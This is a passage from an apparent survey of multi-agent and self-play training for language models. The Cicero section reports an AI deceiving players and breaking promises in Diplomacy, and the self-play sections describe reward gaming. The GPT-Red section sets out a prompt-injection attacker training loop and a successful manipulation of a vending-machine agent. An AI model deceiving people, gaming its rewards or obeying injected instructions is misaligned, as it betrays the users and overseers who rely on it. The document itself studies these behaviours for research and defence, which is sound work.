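Suppose x = 0.2 and y = 0.5. Returning favours only costs player 1, so its ordinary gradient for x is −y = −0.5, and it learns to return fewer. Player 2's gradient for y is 3x − 1 = −0.4, so it learns to do fewer favours. With LOLA, player 1 instead reasons as follows:

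1. Player 2 will change y by η(3x − 1), where η is the size of its learning step.
2. Raising x makes that change more positive, by 3η for each unit of x.
3. A higher y is worth 3 − x = 2.8 to player 1 for each unit of y.
4. The indirect benefit of raising x is therefore 2.8 × 3η. With η = 0.1, this is 0.84.

Adding the ordinary gradient gives −0.5 + 0.84 = +0.34, so player 1 learns to return more favours. Once x passes one third, doing favours pays off for player 2, and it learns to do more of them. In general, if θ₁ and θ₂ are the two policies' parameters and δ is player 1's own step size, the update is

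δ [ ∇_θ₁ V₁ + η (∇_θ₂ V₁)ᵀ ∇_θ₁ ∇_θ₂ V₂ ]

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second combines how much player 1 gains from a change in player 2's policy with how much player 1 can influence that change.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3.

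| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Ordinary learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Two ordinary learners end up defecting, while two LOLA learners mostly settle on tit-for-tat. A player does better by switching to LOLA, whatever method the other player uses. A more elaborate version that modeled its opponent as a LOLA learner did slightly worse against one than plain LOLA did, so there was no sign of an arms race.

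These results depend on strong assumptions. The learner needs the other player's rewards and exact parameters, and it treats the other player as an ordinary learner. In a game about collecting coloured coins, where taking the other player's colour hurts that player, two LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to infer each other's parameters from behaviour, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% that indiscriminate collecting would produce.

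LOLA's assumption that the other agent is an ordinary learner is also false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself. *COLA* tries to make the two agents' assumptions consistent. According to *LOQA* (2024), another successor combines LOLA with a more stable method that has strong convergence guarantees.

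The method does not favour fair outcomes. Player 1 rewards player 2's help only because that makes player 2 more useful, and with other payoffs the same calculation can lead to exploitation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports both cooperation and exploitation among language-model agents trained to influence each other through play alone, without access to parameters. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas and two other games, the shaping agent steered its opponent towards results that maximised its own payoff. In a stag hunt and a modified prisoner's dilemma, it steered both agents towards cooperation. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as when rival sellers learn to keep prices high.

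### Cicero and the question of deception

Diplomacy adds conversation to these mixed motives. Seven players compete for control of Europe, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves at the same time. They need allies, but no promise is binding and only individual players win.

Meta's Cicero, presented in 2022, combined planning with a language model to play the board game Diplomacy. Its planner predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, and chose moves that did well against those predictions. The language model then wrote messages that fitted the planned moves. Meta reported that in 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

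Cicero's developers emphasised their efforts to make it honest, but *AI Deception* (2023) disputes that they succeeded. In one game, Cicero, playing France, conspired with Germany to trick England. After convincing England that it was protecting the North Sea, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In other games it broke agreements, and it once gave a false excuse for a 10-minute outage.

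These cases aren't equally strong evidence. A promise can match Cicero's plan when it is sent and still be broken if the plan later changes, whereas a lie contradicts the plan from the start, as *AI Deception* alleges in England's case. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) offers a way to check for this on a larger scale, by extracting the moves a player promises in messages and comparing them with the orders the player intended beforehand and those it finally gave. Whether or not Cicero's developers wanted it to deceive, its messages led other players to trust plans that it was not following. Making each message honest would not have been enough to prevent this, because Cicero could still change its plans afterwards.

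### The Concordia contest

Diplomacy is one game with fixed rules, so it doesn't show how language-model agents handle unfamiliar social situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that adapted Melting Pot's approach to text. Twenty-five teams took part in the contest, which ran at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. All the agents used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and each team wrote the software around it, such as its memory and planning steps.

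The scenarios involved haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to join a strike, forming an alliance between villages, and playing games on a reality show. In the strike, every worker gains if enough of them stop work, but anyone who keeps working still earns a wage. Teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers tested the agents on 14 hidden ones, with both resident and visitor versions.

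The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score, to 1, the highest. Scores came close to 0.9 in one scenario and were far lower in others. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline designed to act rationally. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The top agents differed most from the baseline in persuasion, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

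Several teams said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so some of the poor results may come from tuning the software too closely to those scenarios. The model also sometimes produced irrelevant text. Using the same model made the comparison between teams fair, but the scores measure only what careful software could get out of a small model from 2024. They are weak evidence of how the much stronger models of 2026 would do in the same scenarios.

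## Self-play and populations in training language models

Self-play can change the model itself, while teams in the Concordia contest could change only the software around a fixed model. Since 2025, researchers have borrowed several parts of AlphaStar's league to train language models this way. In Language Self-Play, one model sets tasks for itself. PopuLoRA trains a population of problem-setters and solvers. OpenAI's GPT-Red attacks other models, which learn to resist it.

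Self-play is appealing partly because it can supply new training tasks. A language model usually learns from tasks people have collected, and it can run out of useful ones, whereas AlphaStar got a new challenge whenever its opponents improved.

### One model as challenger and solver

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) started from a small Meta model with 3 billion parameters. A special prompt makes the model act as the Challenger, which writes an instruction. Without that prompt, the same model acts as the Solver and responds to the instruction. A reward model, a separate network that predicts how much people would like an answer, then scores the response.

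In each round, the Challenger writes several instructions and the Solver answers each of them several times. If V_i is the average score on instruction i, and V is the average over all the instructions, the two roles learn from these differences:

Solver: score of the answer − V_i
Challenger: V − V_i

Suppose the answers to one instruction average 0.8 and the answers to another average 0.4, so V is 0.6. The Challenger gets −0.2 for the easier instruction and +0.2 for the harder one, so it learns to write more instructions like the harder one. The Solver gets +0.3 for an answer to the harder instruction that scores 0.7.

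This game is zero-sum, like StarCraft, but the Challenger can always win by asking for something impossible or meaningless. A penalty for moving away from the original model discourages gibberish, much as a similar penalty kept AlphaStar close to human play. In some runs, the game still degenerated into what the paper calls "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, whether or not code was useful.

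Kuba and colleagues therefore had the original model rate each exchange from 0 to 7, with a point for each criterion it met, such as a clear instruction or a well-organised answer. Both roles received this rating as extra reward, so the game was no longer zero-sum. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

However, none of the seven criteria covers whether the answer is correct. In one sample from the paper, the Challenger generates a request for a submarine that can dive to 100 metres using a single 12-litre scuba tank. The Solver's output warns that this may be impossible, but it still includes a neatly formatted design. It gives the pressure at that depth as 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when the true figure is about 11 times.

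The team measured progress by having GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the original model's on a standard set of instructions. The original model wins, ties and loses equally often against itself, so a model that had learned nothing would win 33% of the time.

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on existing instructions | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the quality rating | 40.1% |
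| Self-play with the quality rating | 40.6% |
| Existing instructions, then self-play without the rating | 40.0% |
| Existing instructions, then self-play with the rating | 43.1% |

Self-play did about as well as training on existing instructions, and improved results a little when used after that training. In the latter case, the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3% on a group of open-ended conversational questions but fell on a group of typical chatbot requests. Kuba and colleagues suspect that the Challenger's instructions were too orderly to prepare the model for real users.

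### Problems that are too easy or too strange

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so the solver can't earn reward by impressing a judge. The problem-setter still needs a reward of its own. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives a common choice:

reward = 1 − s, if 0 < s < 1

where s is the share of attempts that solve the problem. If the solver makes eight attempts, a problem it solves once earns the setter 0.875 and one it solves seven times earns 0.125. Problems that it always or never solves earn nothing. This removes the incentive to set impossible problems, but a problem can be hard without teaching the solver anything useful. *CompassPlay* proposes rewarding the setter for how its problems change the solver.

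Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran such a loop for 200 rounds, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The setter drifted towards long, convoluted statements when its reward depended only on the solve rate. Eventually, more than 80% of its problems had conclusions of the form "this or that or that". These problems were hard enough to earn reward but didn't help the solver with the original ones.

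The team added a Guide, a frozen copy of the model that scores each new problem on how relevant it is to an unsolved problem and how cleanly it is stated. The setter's reward is the solve-rate reward multiplied by the Guide's score, so a hard but messy problem receives little reward. With the Guide, the solver's projected final solve rate was 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Freezing the setter worked less well because the solver soon had little left to learn from its problems, which is direct evidence for keeping an opponent that improves with the learner.

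After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model, which had attempted these same problems throughout training and generated 6.3 million outputs. The method also relied on human judgement, as the team checked the generated problems for flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions until it gave flawed problems lower scores.

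In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that training stability depends less on the reward than on the gate, the rule that decides which proposed tasks enter training. With a strict gate, training stayed stable under every reward they tried, including one that measured only whether the solver's answers agreed with one another. None of the rewards kept training stable without the gate.

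A solver rewarded for agreement among its own answers can earn the maximum reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. This collapse came faster when the setter had access to correct answers. That setter supplied clean tasks, on which the solver could quickly reach agreement without being right.

Bailey and colleagues improved their loop by changing the reward. This doesn't contradict Pu and colleagues, because the loop Bailey's group changed had stopped improving but hadn't collapsed, and Lean already kept false proofs out of the solver's training.

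The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats stability as the central finding of research on this kind of self-play. It also warns that long conversations between copies of a model drift into the same few patterns whatever the starting topic. One remedy it describes is a population whose members evaluate one another.

### A population of teachers and students

In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) blame the collapse on using one network both to set problems and to determine how hard they are. When they trained a single model this way, it soon solved nearly every problem it set itself. Its programs became simpler, and by step 100 the simplest only multiplied a number by three.

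PopuLoRA uses four teachers, which write programming problems, and four students, which solve them. Eight full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model would take a lot of memory, so all eight share one frozen copy. Each member has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. The technique, called LoRA, writes the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices:

new weights = frozen weights + B Aᵀ

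Changing every entry of a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix separately would take 16 million numbers. If A and B each have 32 columns, as in PopuLoRA, the adapter needs only 256,000.

Each training step works as follows:

1. The system pairs each teacher with a student.
2. The teacher writes 72 problems. Some give a program and ask for its output, some ask for an input that would produce a given output, and others ask for the program itself.
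3. The student tries each valid problem eight times, and a program checks the answers by running the code.
4. The teacher earns 1 minus the student's success rate, or nothing if the student never succeeds. An invalid problem costs the teacher 1 point.
5. Reinforcement learning updates all eight adapters.

PopuLoRA pairs teachers with students using prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP). It favours even matches, as AlphaStar's f_var weighting did, whereas AlphaStar's main agents mostly met the opponents that were hardest to beat. A teacher whose student solves nothing earns zero for every valid problem, so the rewards don't distinguish better problems from worse ones.

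The system uses TrueSkill, a rating method that tracks how uncertain each rating is, to predict how even a match will be. A teacher wins if its student solves fewer problems than predicted from the ratings.

Every 10 steps, PopuLoRA removes the lowest-rated quarter of each group, one teacher and one student, and replaces them with altered copies of top-rated members. Some copies have random noise added to their weights or part of their adapter removed, while others combine the adapters of two parents. In separate tests, the replacements returned to their parents' level within 10 to 20 steps. AlphaStar reset its exploiters to the network trained on human games, whereas PopuLoRA's replacements start from adapters that already do well. This saves training time but probably produces less variety.

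Throughout training, the students' success rates fell as the teachers found harder problems and rose as the students caught up. Creus Castanyer and colleagues then tested the models on three sets of programming problems and seven sets of mathematics problems. For the populations, the table gives the students' average score. The teachers scored about the same.

| Training | Average of ten tests | LiveCodeBench, one of the ten |
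|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.8% | 14.3% |
| One model playing both roles | 42.3% | 16.5% |
| One teacher and one student | 45.4% | 17.3% |
| Four teachers and four students | 45.5% | 27.4% |
| Eight of each, with half the training steps | 42.5% | 20.9% |

Giving the two roles separate adapters accounts for almost all of the gain in the average. The population of eight stood out on LiveCodeBench, which uses recent competition problems, but the single pair did better on some of the mathematics tests. The size of the gain over one model is unclear, because the one-model average has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, as large as the gain itself, and the paper's main text gives that model lower scores on most of the tests than its appendix does.

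Each adapter received as much training as the single model, so the population of eight received eight times as much in total. Because the adapters share most of the computation, the run took only 31% longer.

### GPT-Red as a dedicated adversary

GPT-Red, which OpenAI presented in July 2026, looks for ways to make other models misbehave. Its main targets are prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a training loop between an attacker and a set of defenders:

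1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place where the attacker may insert content, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises the attack. It then submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything a real attacker couldn't reach. These earn nothing.
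4. The defender carries on with its task, now with the attack in the material it reads.
5. The attacker earns reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns reward for resisting it and completing the original task, so refusing to do anything is not a winning strategy.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

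In smaller experiments, the team compared three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test and revise its attacks, and a model that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. Later versions of the attacker were also better against nearly every version of the defender, old or new. AlphaStar's team, by contrast, measured forgetting in pure self-play.

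An attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, because one method that works is enough to keep earning reward. The team then trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. The paper doesn't measure how the diversity of attacks changes as defenders are added, so this is more a demonstration than a controlled comparison.

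OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of each set of attacks, and the team kept the stronger half for testing. The team also held out some datasets and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and agentic coding | Robustness above 50%, and up to 89% |
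| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 public contest | Less than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for that contest | None succeeded |
| One difficult class of attacks | Resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't measure how exploitable GPT-5.6 is. People wrote the contest attacks for earlier models. GPT-Red could probe GPT-5.6 during the test, but it had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. KataGo also learned to beat the attackers it had practised against, but then lost to new ones trained against the improved version. A comparable test would train a new attacker against a frozen GPT-5.6 and report how often the attacker wins.

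There is better evidence that GPT-Red is a capable attacker. It found more successful attacks than human testers in the contest scenarios, and it manipulated an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office into selling an expensive item for 50 cents.

### How much of the league remains

Each of these systems uses only some of the league's parts.

| Part of the league | Language Self-Play | PopuLoRA | GPT-Red |
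|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents that improve with the learner | Yes, the same model | Yes | Yes |
| Dedicated adversaries | The Challenger role | Teachers | The attacker |
| Varied population | No | Four teachers, four students | Several defenders |
| Matchmaking by past results | No | Yes | None described |
| Frozen past players | No | No | Earlier GPT models as defenders |

All three use dedicated adversaries and opponents that improve, but matchmaking and frozen past players are less common. PopuLoRA keeps no old teachers, so a student that forgets how to solve an early type of problem may never encounter it again. AlphaStar's exploiters were useful only for improving the main agents, whereas OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to test finished models, and PopuLoRA's teachers become good solvers themselves.

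Poker agents can use more of the league's training methods. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a poker program, which is not a language model, against its strongest past versions ranked by Elo, other old copies, and handwritten players with typical human faults. In a small version of poker, the program won about twice as much per hand from weak players as one trained only against the top-ranked past versions. The chips won or lost give each hand a clear result, and in a game this small a computer can calculate a policy's exploitability exactly.

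### A tournament of hypotheses

Competition can also select among ideas without training a model. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google system that takes a research goal from a scientist and produces hypotheses and research proposals. Several agents, all based on Google's Gemini models, divide the work. A tournament determines which ideas the system keeps, and Gemini's weights stay the same.

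Hypotheses compete in a tournament, and each has an Elo rating. A Ranking agent compares two at a time in a simulated scientific debate and declares a winner. Matchmaking prioritizes similar, newer and top-ranked hypotheses. Another agent refines and combines hypotheses, and the results also enter the tournament. Gemini writes, judges and revises the hypotheses.

The team first checked whether ratings rose as the system spent more time on a problem. Across 203 research goals, they divided each run's hypotheses into ten groups by age, and the newest groups had the highest ratings. On 15 harder goals chosen by biomedical experts, Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually earned higher ratings than both the experts' best guesses and the answers of other AI models.

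Gemini produced all of these ratings, so they could rise because the ideas improved or because the ideas came to resemble the kind Gemini rates highly. Experts also rated hypotheses on 11 problems without knowing which system had written them, and gave Co-Scientist the highest average marks for novelty and impact. This supports the quality of the system's output as a whole, but the sample is small, and ratings of novelty and impact are still opinions.

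Laboratory tests are a stronger check. Some of the drugs that Co-Scientist proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia worked against cancer cells in the laboratory, and experiments on small lab-grown liver tissues supported some of its proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis. Its proposed explanation for how certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species matched a result that researchers had found but not yet published.

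Experts helped in all three cases, including with choosing which drugs to test. The experiments show that the system can produce good ideas, but not how well its ratings separate good ideas from bad ones. To measure that, researchers would also have to test a sample of low-rated hypotheses.

### Who decides who won

A program can read the result of a StarCraft match with very little computation, and the result is indisputable. The league depends on millions of such results, because they provide both the reward and the win rates that PFSP uses to choose opponents. Lean can check proofs, and a Python interpreter can test programs, almost as easily and reliably. Many prompt injections also have a clear outcome, such as whether the model revealed a secret code. A laboratory experiment can settle a scientific question, but nobody can run one for every pair of hypotheses.

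In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found that research on self-play is concentrated in areas where a computer can check the answers. They also show that when one mathematics model trained on its own unchecked answers, its average score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, but further rounds added little or lowered the score. They suggest that errors in the model's answers had built up in its training data.

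For open-ended tasks, another model usually acts as the judge. Yu and colleagues tested such judges on 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With a written list of criteria, it reached 75%. The pairs were deliberately difficult, so a judge would make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers, but self-play tends to lead models toward the difficult cases.

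More comparisons would cancel out a judge's random mistakes, as luck evens out over many StarCraft matches, but they wouldn't correct a consistent preference for longer answers. An exploiter in AlphaStar's league could win only by finding a weakness in its opponent. If a model judges the matches, an exploiter can also win by finding a weakness in the judge. The main agent would then learn to copy the trick or defend against it instead of getting better at the task.

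## Teams of language-model agents in products

In products built from several language-model agents, the whole team works on the user's task, whereas AlphaStar's league trained 12 agents but used only the main ones to play people. The language-model agents are often copies of one or two models, and how they work together usually depends more on written instructions than on joint training.

### Four ways to arrange a team

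The designs differ mainly in who assigns the work and what each agent can see.

| Arrangement | Who assigns the work | What each agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with subagents | One agent, which divides the task and combines the results | Subagents see their own assignments, and the orchestrator sees their reports |
| Fixed pipeline | The developer, in advance | The output of the previous stage |
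| Debate or voting | The developer, who gives every agent the same question | In a debate, the other agents' answers; in a vote, only the question |
| Swarm | The agents themselves | A shared channel, such as a forum or group chat |

A single agent keeps what it has read in one context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once. A team has more room because each member has its own window. But the members have to share their findings in messages, and short messages leave things out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*.

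Each arrangement of agents has its own typical mistakes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from forecasting. In a pipeline, later agents produced a confident probability without checking that earlier ones had found real evidence. When agents criticised one another's forecasts, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. A group that had to reach a consensus drifted towards the midpoint. These are single cases, so they don't show how common each mistake is.

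Some systems combine these arrangements. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), an orchestrator creates tasks for up to 16 subagents, and the agents also share a message board. A subagent that finishes its task becomes a reviewer when it is next idle. To delay consensus, the software withholds the orchestrator's tool for sending the final report until the other agents have finished or run out of time.

The AI Village is closer to a pure swarm. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes its 27 agents, which run on models from several companies, share a group chat and work eight hours a day on goals that last one to three weeks. In one session, they took five minutes to turn a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Each addition made sense given the previous ones, and the agents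 praised one another's ideas instead of cutting any.

### One research request, step by step

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator system built on Claude, the company's family of language models. One test question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A request like this goes through six steps:

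1. The lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan in a separate memory. Its context window holds 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and a long search could push the plan out.
2. It creates subagents, usually three to five at a time. Each one receives an objective, a format for its results, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. For the board members, the lead agent might give each subagent a different group of companies.
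3. The subagents search at the same time. Each judges what it has found before choosing its next search, and none can see the others' work.
4. The lead agent waits for the whole group, combines the findings and decides whether anything is missing. If so, it creates more subagents.
5. A citation agent goes through the report and finds the source for each claim.
6. The user receives the report with its citations.

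On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. When asked to identify a set of board members, the team found them, while a single agent that searched one step at a time did not.

Much of the engineering went into the assignments in step 2. When an early lead agent simply asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Early versions also created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. The instructions now call for one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Step 4 remains a bottleneck because one slow subagent holds up the whole system and the lead agent can't redirect it.

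A team also costs more to run because it uses more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic reports the 90.2% gain without a comparison at equal token use, so some of it may come simply from reading more. Its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, supports this explanation, since token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in scores. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens.

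Using a better model can be cheaper than either approach. Switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger performance gain than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget. Anthropic also warned that teams of agents suit research better than most programming, which has fewer parts that agents can work on separately.

### Training an orchestrator

Anthropic improved its lead agent mostly by rewriting the agent's instructions, whereas the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to delegate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reviewed such systems and counted Kimi K2.5 as the only commercial one whose developer had explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning.

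According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are frozen copies from an earlier point in training, so they don't change while the orchestrator learns to use them. When a team gives a wrong answer, it can be hard to tell whether a subagent failed or the orchestrator divided the task badly, which is the credit assignment problem again. Moonshot avoids this problem by treating the subagents' reports as part of the orchestrator's environment, much like web search results.

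The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, depends on the quality of the final result. With r_perf alone, the orchestrator can get stuck doing all the work itself, so r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents. The orchestrator could then earn reward by creating subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards the share of assigned tasks that subagents complete. Training gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, leaving r_perf as the only reward.

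Moonshot limits the length of each attempt by its critical steps:

critical steps = Σ_t (S_main,t + max_i S_sub,i,t)

Here S_main,t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i,t is the number that subagent i takes. Only the slowest subagent in each stage adds to the total. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 38 steps, the stage counts as 1 + 38 = 39 steps. If the orchestrator divides the same 60 steps evenly, the stage counts as 21. Adding a fourth subagent that repeats 15 steps of another's search leaves the count at 21. The limit therefore favors an even division of work, but because it measures waiting time and not tokens, it does not discourage waste by a subagent that finishes early.

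The training tasks included wide searches, long documents and large batches of downloads that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limit. The prompts didn't include instructions for the orchestrator to work in parallel. In Moonshot's own tests on wide searches, the trained system finished up to 4.5 times sooner than a single agent and raised the F1 score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of a list, from 72.8% to 79.0%.

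Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5 can run up to 100 subagents, and its successor K2.6 up to 300. Running more subagents at once doesn't necessarily save more time, because some of the gain can be lost to waiting and repeated work. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many subagents each model kept busy on average and how much time this saved compared with running them one after another. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents busy, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

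Kimi's frozen subagents help the orchestrator, whereas AlphaStar's league used frozen agents as opponents. The method Moonshot describes has no equivalent of the league's exploiters, so no agent is assigned to find tasks that the orchestrator divides badly.

*s³* (2026) trains a swarm of agents together, with messages between agents and one shared reward. Every agent can learn to cooperate, but each must learn while its teammates change, as in the StarCraft teams. To separate the effects of communication and shared reward, the project also trained teams that couldn't communicate and teams whose members earned individual rewards.

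### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

Kim and colleagues ran the most systematic test of whether more agents do better. They gave every system the same prompts and tools and compared five arrangements:

- one agent
- independent agents, whose answers a final step joins together without checking them
- an orchestrator with subagents
- agents that debate until they reach a consensus
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct contact between subagents

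They tested these arrangements with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations. The table gives average success rates for three of the arrangements.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | 56% | 62% |
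| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Debate did slightly better than a single agent on office work (66%) and web research (35%). Across all tasks and team designs, the average change from using a team was −0.3%.

The difference between finance and Minecraft comes from how the tasks divide. For a question about a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on the business. In Minecraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns: it looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. An orchestrator used three subagents for the same task, but only the one assigned to do the crafting was necessary. It assigned another to the recipe and a third to check an inventory that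 every agent could already see.

The design with independent agents joined all their answers together, mistakes included, so its poor results don't apply to voting, which can outweigh one agent's mistake. Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with an orchestrator. Those figures are estimates of extra work, based on the records of each run. The share of tasks that failed increased by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3.

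Their statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations it had not been fitted to, compared with 20% for a random choice. They also propose a rule that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule fitted 15 of 16 cases in the bug-fixing and command-line tests. But the model's term for this rule is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for there being only six sets of tasks. With that correction, the model supports only the conclusion that teams tend to do well where single agents do well.

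### Counting the tokens

Kim and colleagues say that they gave teams and single agents equal token budgets, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, but this is hard to reconcile with their other figures. A single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token as a team with an orchestrator, although both succeeded about 46% of the time. If both had used the same number of tokens, their successes per token would be nearly equal. The study also matched the maximum number of steps, so perhaps the teams had the same allowance and used more of it. In that case, the average change of −0.3% overstates how well teams perform for the same number of tokens, and extra tokens may explain part of their gain in finance.

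Talking uses up a fixed budget quickly. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew with the number of agents, n, roughly as

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

One agent took about 7 turns. By this formula, ten agents would take 157, although that figure is an extrapolation because the formula comes from small teams. With a total of 4,800 tokens, the single agent could spend about 670 on each turn and the team about 30. Kim and colleagues conclude that in teams of more than three or four, each agent has too few tokens for reasoning. This limit should matter less in products with much larger budgets.

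In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in debate with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which studied teams that build applications, found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, tokens per agent rose, and so did the total, which is what a customer pays for.

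When orchestrator teams did web research with models from each of three companies, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator outperformed weak subagents under a strong one. Anthropic's research system used its stronger model as the orchestrator. It would be worth testing that system on the same questions with the stronger model as the subagents instead.

### How teams go wrong

Success rates don't show why a team failed. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues looked for reasons in the records of seven popular systems. They studied 150 records closely with expert annotators and identified 14 kinds of failure. Agreement between the annotators was 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then applied the list to more than 1,600 records. The examples in the table come from the systems described above.

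| Type of failure | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | A lead agent gives vague instructions |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | A group suppresses a correct minority view |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | A pipeline never checks its early evidence |

The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Design problems are the largest group of failures, so developers can probably prevent many failures by writing clearer roles and assignments. But a single agent could also make some of these mistakes, such as misreading vague instructions or skipping a check, so a catalogue of team failures can't show how many were caused by using a team. The systems also used models from 2025 or earlier.

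*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) focuses on what agents say to one another over several rounds, and its categories can help detect a failure early. It studied only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so a habit common in them, such as ignoring another agent's objection, might be just as common in discussions that reach the right one.

### Searching for software flaws

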